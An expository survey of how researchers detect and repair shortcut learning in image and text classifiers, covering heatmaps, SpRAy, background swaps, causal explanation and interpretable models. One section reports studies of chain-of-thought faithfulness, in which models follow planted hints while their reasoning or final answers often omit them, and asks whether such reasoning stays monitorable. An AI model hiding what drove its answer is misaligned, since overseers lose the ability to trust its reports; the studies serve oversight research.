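Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the two classifiers reached these similar scores in different ways. For the deep network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the brightest area in some heatmaps was the lower left corner, where the picture had a copyright tag. The team then searched the collection, which researchers had used for almost a decade without noticing the tags, and found them in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

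Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap, which might highlight a watermark merely because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) tests this possibility under controlled conditions.

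Only a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, so the tag cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and their heatmaps highlighted hurdles and other equipment. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the deep network did not rely on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate statistics for each part of the picture, so it easily learns an object that always appears in the same corner. The deep network had also been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, so it needed to learn less from the small collection with the tags.

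### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Finding the tag took people who looked at heatmaps one by one, which is impractical for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person need inspect only a few from each group:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
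3. Measure how similar each heatmap is to its nearest neighbours.
4. Use these similarities to divide the heatmaps into groups.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the mathematics for one version. The similarity of neighbouring heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

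sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

and it counts as zero for heatmaps that are not neighbours. If S is the table of all similarities and D is a diagonal table with each heatmap's total, the method computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S. These numbers indicate how well the heatmaps separate. If they formed k groups with no similarity between groups, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. With real heatmaps there are a few small eigenvalues and then a jump, and the position of the jump suggests how many groups to look for.

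SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two both highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy probably separated these two because the tag lands in a different place when the heatmaps are shrunk to a common shape. One shortcut can therefore appear as several groups, and a person has to notice that they belong together.

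SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sensible on horses. This network accepts only square pictures, so a program had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. The filling around aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat such margins as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed how the program filled the margins, the network's output changed strongly. This is the clearest case here of attribution revealing an unsuspected shortcut and an edit then confirming it.

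Delzer and Bender had much less success with SpRAy on harder pictures. They trained classifiers on collections of 1,000 pictures in which a known feature, the shortcut, went with one class 98% of the time, so the combinations that broke the pattern had only ten pictures each. SpRAy separated the pictures almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was the strength of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, only 20% of the pictures SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. When the shortcut was a person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

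The heatmaps sometimes grouped by something other than the shortcut. In one set of tissue images, a black bar across a few pictures stood out more than the colour difference between images from two hospitals. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps and draw the boundaries by hand. They needed many attempts even though they knew which shortcut they were looking for, and a developer who didn't know might not recognise the right grouping.

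### Flaws that pass from one model to many

Many developers now train a small classifier on the output of a foundation model instead of training a classifier from scratch. A foundation model is a large network that has learned to turn pictures into lists of numbers (representations), often without class labels (unsupervised learning). In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in such networks. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, warns that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to all the specialised models built on it.

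There was no class label to explain, so the team explained the similarity between pictures. They multiplied the representations of two pictures to get a similarity score, then used BiLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, to divide that score among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

One medical example is a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays, built by adding a small classifier to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The X-rays came from two sources, a large archive with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller mixed collection from GitHub. Overall accuracy, weighted equally between the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier got every archive image right but only 75.2% of the GitHub images, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub patients without COVID-19. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images to written annotations on both X-rays.

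When the team computed these explanations, they already knew that the classifier did badly on one source, although BiLRP did not use that information. The false alarms fit the explanation, since text on an X-ray does not distinguish the GitHub patients with COVID-19 from those without. But they are weak evidence for it, because the test set had only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19, so 40% is ten false alarms, and images from many hospitals could be harder to classify for other reasons.

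A test with garbage trucks gives better evidence of reliance on context. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, a general-purpose foundation model, represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Earlier researchers had reported that ordinary classifiers used logos to recognize this class. Kauffmann and colleagues then added a logo to every test picture, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of classifiers built on two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

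On fish, the explanations for all three models highlighted people in the picture instead of the fish. The team checked this by testing only on pictures that contained people, with the classes rebalanced:

| Classifier built on | All fish pictures | Only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| A network trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% |

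Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem more to how these models are trained than to the pictures they are trained on. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle makes the crops easy to match. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and written words and faces in the pictures help it do that. So more data of the same kind might not remove the problem.

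In their last example, an ordinary heatmap would have been misleading. A simple inspection program detected faulty products by measuring how much their pictures differed, pixel by pixel, from pictures of sound ones. It scored surprisingly well (an F1 of 0.92). The heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some stray relevance in the background. The team had to divide each score between coarse and fine detail to see that the background relevance came from very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

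### Repairing a classifier once the shortcut is known

Two repairs depended on knowing what the model was using. Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the shared model, CLIP, instead of each classifier built on it. They removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. For the inspection program, blurring every picture before shrinking it raised the F1 score under the new shrinking method from 0.80 to 0.93.

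Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing an ordinary classifier:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which shortcut and class are no longer linked.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups it handles worst.
- P-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's internal numbers corresponds to the shortcut, and removes the differences between pictures along it.
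- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to that direction.
- CFKD makes altered pictures that change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, checks them. If the true class has not changed, the picture goes into the training data with its original label.

Each score below is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier that relies only on the shortcut gets about 50%.

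| Task and shortcut | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; watermark strength | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer; hospital colour, in both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer; hospital colour, in one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

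CFKD came first in six of the nine tests that Delzer and Bender ran, but Bender is one of its inventors. In these tests, CFKD's teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a real shortcut problem may not have. The other four methods need labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. RR-ClArC's score on the follicles fell from 79.8% with the true labels to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy, lower than with no repair. Choosing the best version of each repair was also unreliable, because in most tests the validation set had only two pictures for each rare combination.

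A network can also return to a shortcut by another internal route after a repair. Le and colleagues' experiment on skin images, in which cutting off the neurons for the coloured patch hardly helped, shows how hard it is to remove one from the inside. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, remove it from the pictures instead. They write each picture x as a sum of patterns from a fixed list, such as short edges or pen strokes, plus a remainder:

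x = d₀ + α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K

Here d₁ to d_K are the patterns, α₁ to α_K are their strengths in this picture, most of them zero, and d₀ is the remainder. The team then scores patterns instead of pixels, for example by occlusion, which here means subtracting one pattern at a time. If a pattern is an artefact, the team removes it from the input. According to Schnake and colleagues, this blocks the shortcut whichever internal route the network might use. The method works only if the listed patterns can express the shortcut.

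Other researchers now find and repair shortcuts without heatmaps. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) examined a classifier for freight and passenger railway cars, built on the foundation model DINOv3. They took a public list of 6,144 visual features, generated pictures with one feature changed at a time, and ranked the features by how often the change reversed the classifier's prediction. Graffiti ranked high, as earlier work had suggested, but so did rail tracks, which nobody had reported. The edited pictures also showed that the feature's name was imprecise, because the classifier relied on a central view down a receding track and not on rails anywhere in the picture. One round of CFKD raised average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of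 the remaining errors.

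## The view that only changing the input shows reliance

Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected the copyright tag because of a heatmap, but they established that the classifier relied on it by editing pictures and checking the output. Some researchers conclude that only such edits show reliance, and that a heatmap is at best a guide to what to edit. On this view, the way to test whether a model uses the background is to keep the object, change the background and see whether the output changes.

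Occlusion scores are based on the same idea, but each score applies to one region of a single picture. The experiments below measure the effect of one named property, usually the background, across many pictures.

### Swapped, mismatched and noisy backgrounds

The most direct experiment is to swap backgrounds. Researchers mark the pixels that belong to the object, cut it out and paste it into a scene from another picture. They then compare the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairings of object and background.

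The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. Its pictures show waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*), so about 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. Researchers report both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. A model that used only the background would misclassify every bird on an unusual background, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

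Another design leaves the scene in place and adds random noise to one part of it. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, state the reasoning: if a model does not use a region, noise in that region should have no effect, so a drop in accuracy means that the model does use it. Write m for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and n for the noise. The two altered pictures are

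noisy object = clip(x + n·m), noisy background = clip(x + n·(1 − m))

where "clip" keeps every pixel within the permitted range. A model that copes well with all noise will show only a small gap between the two conditions, whatever it relies on. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible at that level of accuracy:

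relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their average. If a model scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the result is 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. A negative value means noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

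### Robust models that relied more on the background

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues applied this test to about 26,000 pictures in ten classes, in which paid workers had outlined the objects. All their models classified at least 90% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise in the background, but for ships, background noise often reduced it more.

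Among the convolutional networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested (these build up a picture from small local patterns), the adversarially trained ones had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, well below that of networks with standard training. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny, deliberately misleading changes to make models harder to fool. The result was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily fooled. SimCLR networks had the next lowest sensitivity, and CLIP's way of training also lowered it. This fits Kauffmann and colleagues' later finding that such models compared fish pictures by the people in them.

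Singla and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale. They tested 42 models on about 227,000 pictures from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with masks marking features that belong to the object. On their version of the measure, adversarial training lowered the score of one family of convolutional networks from 0.44 to 0.38. CLIP models built as transformers, a design in which every patch of the picture can use information from every other patch, relied least on the object. Two other networks differed by only 0.37 percentage points in ordinary accuracy, but by 9.23 points when noise covered everything except the object.

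The two studies agree less about transformers in general. Singla and colleagues reported an average of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks. Moayeri and colleagues found that transformers sometimes did worse than convolutional networks under light noise but shifted towards the object as the noise increased. A model's reliance on the background can therefore depend on how much noise the experimenter adds. Singla and colleagues used a single, fairly low noise level, which may account for part of the difference between the studies.

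Moayeri and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for their models. The heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for every type of model, so they did not show the large differences found in the noise test. Supporters of intervention can fairly cite this as a case where someone relying on heatmaps alone would have missed the main result.

### CLIP and its successors

In 2026, Roder and Schweighofer repeated the Waterbirds test with both standard and newer models. CLIP, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL classified the birds using only their pretraining, with no training on the Waterbirds images.

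| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on all four combinations | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Standard training without the unusual pairings | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Training with swapped backgrounds, without the unusual pairings | 95.1% | 92.2% |

The 240 birds on unusual backgrounds made a large difference to standard training. For the last row, Roder and Schweighofer had a program cut out the training birds and paste them onto random backgrounds, and the network no longer needed real examples of unusual pairings. Qwen3-VL did much worse without the instruction to ignore the background.

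CLIP's score is harder to interpret. Guessing would give about 50%, so some of its errors may come from not knowing which species count as waterbirds. CLIP did far better on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In one test with changed pairings of breed and setting, it reached 95.5% overall and 90.3% in the worst group, compared with 80.8% and 34.5% for a network with standard training. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP had seen many dogs in training and that these breeds have no strong link to particular places. A model's reliance on background in one task therefore does not reliably predict its reliance in another.

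Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) asked in *Concept Regions Matter* how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. They built the COVAR dataset from 50 photographs in each of 33 ImageNet classes. They used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track, which gave 33,000 pictures. A standard CLIP model's accuracy on these pictures was on average 23.78 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

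The team then looked for the part of the picture behind each wrong answer. Their method groups patches that CLIP represents in similar ways, blocks the network from using each group in turn, and measures how much this weakens the match between the picture and the predicted label. An error counts as background-driven if the important patches lie mostly outside the object. Only 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven, while 43.7% were confusions between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, with the important patches on the animal.

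Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove reliance on the background. They have good evidence from another part of COVAR, where they changed the object's size and the viewpoint. Each change lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy to about 25%. But the share of errors driven by the background doubled to 33.9% when the size changed, and stayed nearly the same, at 16.8%, when the viewpoint changed.

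The 15.6% figure may still underestimate the background's influence. Suppose a model labels a cow on a beach as a horse. The important patches for "horse" lie on the animal, so the error counts as object-driven, yet the model might have predicted "cow" if the animal had been on grass. The drop in accuracy includes such errors, along with the effect of any damage the editing program did to the object.

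Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models. Their accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%, and larger models generally scored higher. But one of the largest models still relied on backgrounds, which caused 32.7% of its errors when objects changed size.

One can also remove the object and keep the context. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, on pictures that contain only an object's usual surroundings. In 56% to 65% of them, the model answered that the missing object was present. These errors are easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy, because the model could not have misread an object that was absent.

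### Editing words

Text has no background to swap, but a program can remove a suspicious word or pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" goes with contradiction. That is a fact about the data, and a model trained on it may or may not use the word. Their procedure separates the two questions:

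1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that answers yes or no for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label, and a second set of examples must confirm the link.
3. The classifier has to give the associated label unusually often in examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
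4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The small program checks the removal, and another language model checks the meaning.
5. If the probability of the associated label falls by a clear margin, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.

Ten patterns passed the statistical test. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT, an older language model, and six for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of it. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, so anyone who studied only the data would have listed it as a serious shortcut, but the edits did not confirm it for either model.

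Ravuru and Srivastava expected no shortcuts in classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, because words that express sentiment are legitimate evidence for that task. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. The classifier may still use such words, since the edits had to keep the review's sentiment and so left other evidence for the same label. The result comes from a single training run of one model and suggests that the classifier did not depend on any particular word.

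The edits are imperfect. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept the correct label. When several patterns appear in one text, the procedure removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same kind of experiment can test whether this text lists what the model relied on. Researchers ask a question with and without a planted cue, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the answer changes to match the cue, the cue influenced it, and an accurate account of the reasons should mention the cue.

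*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) collects 10,506 answers from models with public weights, all influenced by a misleading hint. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.9% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 32.9%. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%, so someone who reads only the final answer would miss it about two times in three.

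These figures depend on what counts as a mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* uses keywords, which is a generous standard. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of faithful reasoning was 82.6% when a pipeline based partly on keywords did the scoring and 69.7% when another language model did. For hints about the user's opinion, the two scorers differed by 43 percentage points. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) sets a stricter standard, because a model can note that the user prefers an answer and then endorse that answer without ever saying that the preference decided the matter. It counts the cases in which the answer follows the cue but the reasoning records no decision to do so:

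unreported influence = share of answers that follow the cue · (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If 40% of answers follow the cue and three quarters of those record the decision, the unreported influence is 10%.

The most recent results, from October 2026, are more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with cues that take some work, such as arithmetic, to decode. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have used the cue silently, perhaps because later stages of training reinforce the habit. None was told to hide its reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a model with a reason to conceal something.

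All these experiments show that the cue changed the answer, but not that the written reasoning produced it. Testing that would require changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed with it.

### Explanation as a causal question

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) generalizes the case for intervention by arguing that questions about explanation are questions about causes. Karimi claims that researchers disagree about explanations because they rarely say which causal question they are answering. The paper lists six questions in three pairs. The first two are how the data is distributed and what produced it. The next two are how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work. The last two are why the model made a particular decision and why that decision would have been different with another input. The pairs correspond to three levels of causal knowledge: observing,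 intervening, and working out what would have happened in a particular case.

The detector that ignores grass, with output 0.05 + 0.90o, shows the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose again that half the pictures show a cow on grass and the other half show neither. The average output is 0.50 whether we put grass into every picture or remove it from every picture. If we only observe the pictures, the output seems to depend heavily on grass, because it averages 0.95 among pictures with grass and 0.05 among the rest. In causal notation, do(b = 1) means that we set the grass ourselves, and b = 1 means that we found it there.

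Karimi then proves two theorems, that the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six questions and that any other such model gets at least one of them wrong. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and a probability distribution for outside influences. The proofs follow closely from the definitions, because Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one question. Nobody has the true model, but Karimi defends the theorems as an ideal to aim for, comparable to the best possible classifier, which is also unavailable.

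The distinction between a trained model and the world is the more useful part of the argument. Anyone who can run a classifier can change its input and observe the result, without having to infer causes from correlations. Telling a rejected applicant what would happen after a pay rise also requires knowing how income affects savings and debts, which is much harder to learn. Karimi concedes that heatmaps and similar methods may be good enough for noticing patterns or anomalies. Critics also doubt that equations between variables match the way people explain things, since people tend to think about objects and forces.

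### Pictures unlike any the model has seen

Editing a picture can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to its usual behaviour, as the pasted patches did with Nauta and colleagues' second skin-cancer network. A network may likewise react to noise in a region it doesn't normally use. Singla and colleagues' reasoning therefore shows that the output depends on the region, but not that the model learned to use what is normally there.

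Comparing noise on the object with noise in the background partly addresses this, since a generally fragile model will perform worse with either. To find important regions without painting over pixels, Agarwal and colleagues block the network's access to chosen patches at every layer. This avoids visible artefacts such as black squares or blurred areas, but losing part of its input also puts the network in an unfamiliar state.

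A third solution is to make the edits realistic. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) use a program that generates pictures of faces. It has thousands of internal settings, many of which control one visible property, such as eyebrow shape or lighting. They change one setting at a time and record which changes lower a classifier's confidence by at least 40%. They tested two classifiers that detect glasses, with accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17%. For the first, 65% of the influential settings had to do with glasses, and the rest included settings for eyebrows and clothing. For the second, only 41% had to do with glasses, and the rest included settings for face width and lighting.

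The settings do not separate properties perfectly. Changing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows too, and Chen and colleagues then count the setting as relevant. The method also needs a good picture generator for the subject, which is easier to find for faces than for X-rays. Unedited photographs avoid these problems but bring back the older problem of properties that vary together. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, flamingos in unusual places may also stand in unusual poses.

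### Knowing what to change

An experimenter has to choose what to edit, and swapping the background cannot reveal that a model relies on a watermark on the object. The methods of Ravuru and Srivastava and of Chen and colleagues reduce this difficulty by proposing what to edit, but both are limited. The first cannot find a pattern that no short program can express, such as a writing style, and the second can vary only what its generator has learned to draw. Chen and colleagues also use gradients to choose which settings to try, so their experiment begins with a kind of attribution score. Many researchers similarly use scores to suggest an edit, then make the edit to test the suggestion.

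### When the background is good evidence

People also use context, sometimes rightly. Singla and colleagues give the example of a lit match, whose flame can be bright enough to hide the matchstick but is good evidence that one is there. In their data, a mountain is part of what makes something a valley or a volcano, but it is only a common background for an alpine ibex. A test that counts every use of the background as a fault would penalise a model for sensible behaviour.

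The usual reply is that an intervention measures how much a model relies on the background, but not whether it should. That depends on the task and on whether the link between background and label will hold where people use the model. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing such features lowered accuracy, more for some groups than for others.

But a model can rely less on context without performing worse. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the object in some training pictures and penalized the networks for sensitivity to those regions. Accuracy with noisy surroundings rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures from 74.4% to 75.0%. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning*, additional training cut LLaVA's reports of absent objects to between 12% and 23%, and one version of the retrained model raised the F1 score on a separate test from 87.0 to 93.2. In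 both cases, the models had relied on context more than necessary.

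## The view that high-stakes models should be readable by design

Swapping backgrounds and rewriting sentences test from the outside what a model relies on. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers of models for bail, parole or medical decisions should avoid needing such tests by building interpretable models. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and that black boxes are seldom necessary.

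One argument for readable models is that explanations of complicated models are unreliable. Suppose someone explains a complicated model with a simpler one. If the two always gave the same answer, nobody would need the complicated model. So if the complicated model is needed, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for 10% of inputs, and the user cannot tell which ones.

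An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Since race correlates with both, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted its own linear model with race as a feature and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

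The argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not against every simple statement about one. Nauta and colleagues found that a pasted patch reversed most cancer diagnoses. That finding is much simpler than the network but still true, because it is not meant to predict every output. Rudin separately objects that partial explanations leave out too much. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog, so neither explains why the network chose the husky.

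Rudin also worries about how people use COMPAS scores. The scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this. Those judges would face the same difficulty as Badgeley and colleagues' radiologists, who could not tell what a score already included. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a 130-entry form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

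### Rules, points and curves

The simplest readable models are short lists of rules. Rudin gives one for predicting arrest within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This is weaker evidence against complicated models than it seems, because secrecy, more than complexity, keeps people from reading COMPAS. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it.

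A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list f that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS can rule out most of the enormous number of possible lists without checking each one, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

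A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. One that Rudin helped develop predicts arrest within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and it subtracts one for being 40 or older. Two other items about prior arrests can add a point each.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

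These risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Doctors have long made such tables by hand, but here a program chose both the features and the points. This is harder than fitting an ordinary regression because the points must be whole numbers. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier but tends to give less accurate models.

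Points suit yes-or-no facts better than quantities such as age. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. Many versions also include terms for pairs of features:

log odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve a person can look at, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map over two features. The earlier cow detector has this form, with 0.55ob as its pair term, except that it uses confidence instead of log odds. A reader of the formula can see that 0.55 of the output requires both cow and grass, and does not have to decide how to divide it between them.

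### The curve for asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned this too. They could have corrected this error, but they did not know what other errors the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight.

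The program had learned the rule correctly from its data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The labels recorded deaths after treatment, but the hospital needed to know the risk without it. Testing the program on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the rule was true of them too.

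Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on data from 14,199 of these patients, with 46 features for each. They also trained additive models on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
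| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The pneumonia model again gave asthma a negative risk score, which was visible in a single graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed the same pattern, which may have the same cause. Researchers on the original project had missed these two cases. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, suggests that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern.

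Someone who suspected asthma could have found its effect in the neural network by switching the asthma entry on and off. But that effect can depend on every other feature, so a few trials might mislead. In an additive model without pair terms for asthma, the graph for asthma shows its whole effect on the log odds, and a doctor who looks through all the graphs will see it even without suspecting it beforehand.

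An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it. Deleting it means asthma no longer affects the prediction, even though patients with asthma are at higher risk if untreated. Redrawing it requires a number that isn't in the data. Retraining without the feature might not help much either, since related features such as wheezing could take over part of its role. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original version correct for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under normal care.

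Most graphs are harder to judge than the one for asthma. In the graph for age, predicted risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, and that the second may reflect different treatment of the very old or a quirk of the model. They warn against reading the curves as causal effects, because a curve can change when developers add or remove a correlated feature. A model may even use one feature (a suppressor variable) only to cancel noise in another, and a reader could easily misunderstand its graph.

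### Many models that are nearly as good

Rudin's claim that black boxes are seldom necessary draws on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. For many collections of data, quite different models predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class F whose average loss L on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best:

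Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

If this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose every complicated model in F has a simple model within some distance δ. Then if the set contains a complicated model and every model within δ of it, the set must also contain a simple one. Large sets are more likely to contain such a neighbourhood, although size alone does not guarantee it.

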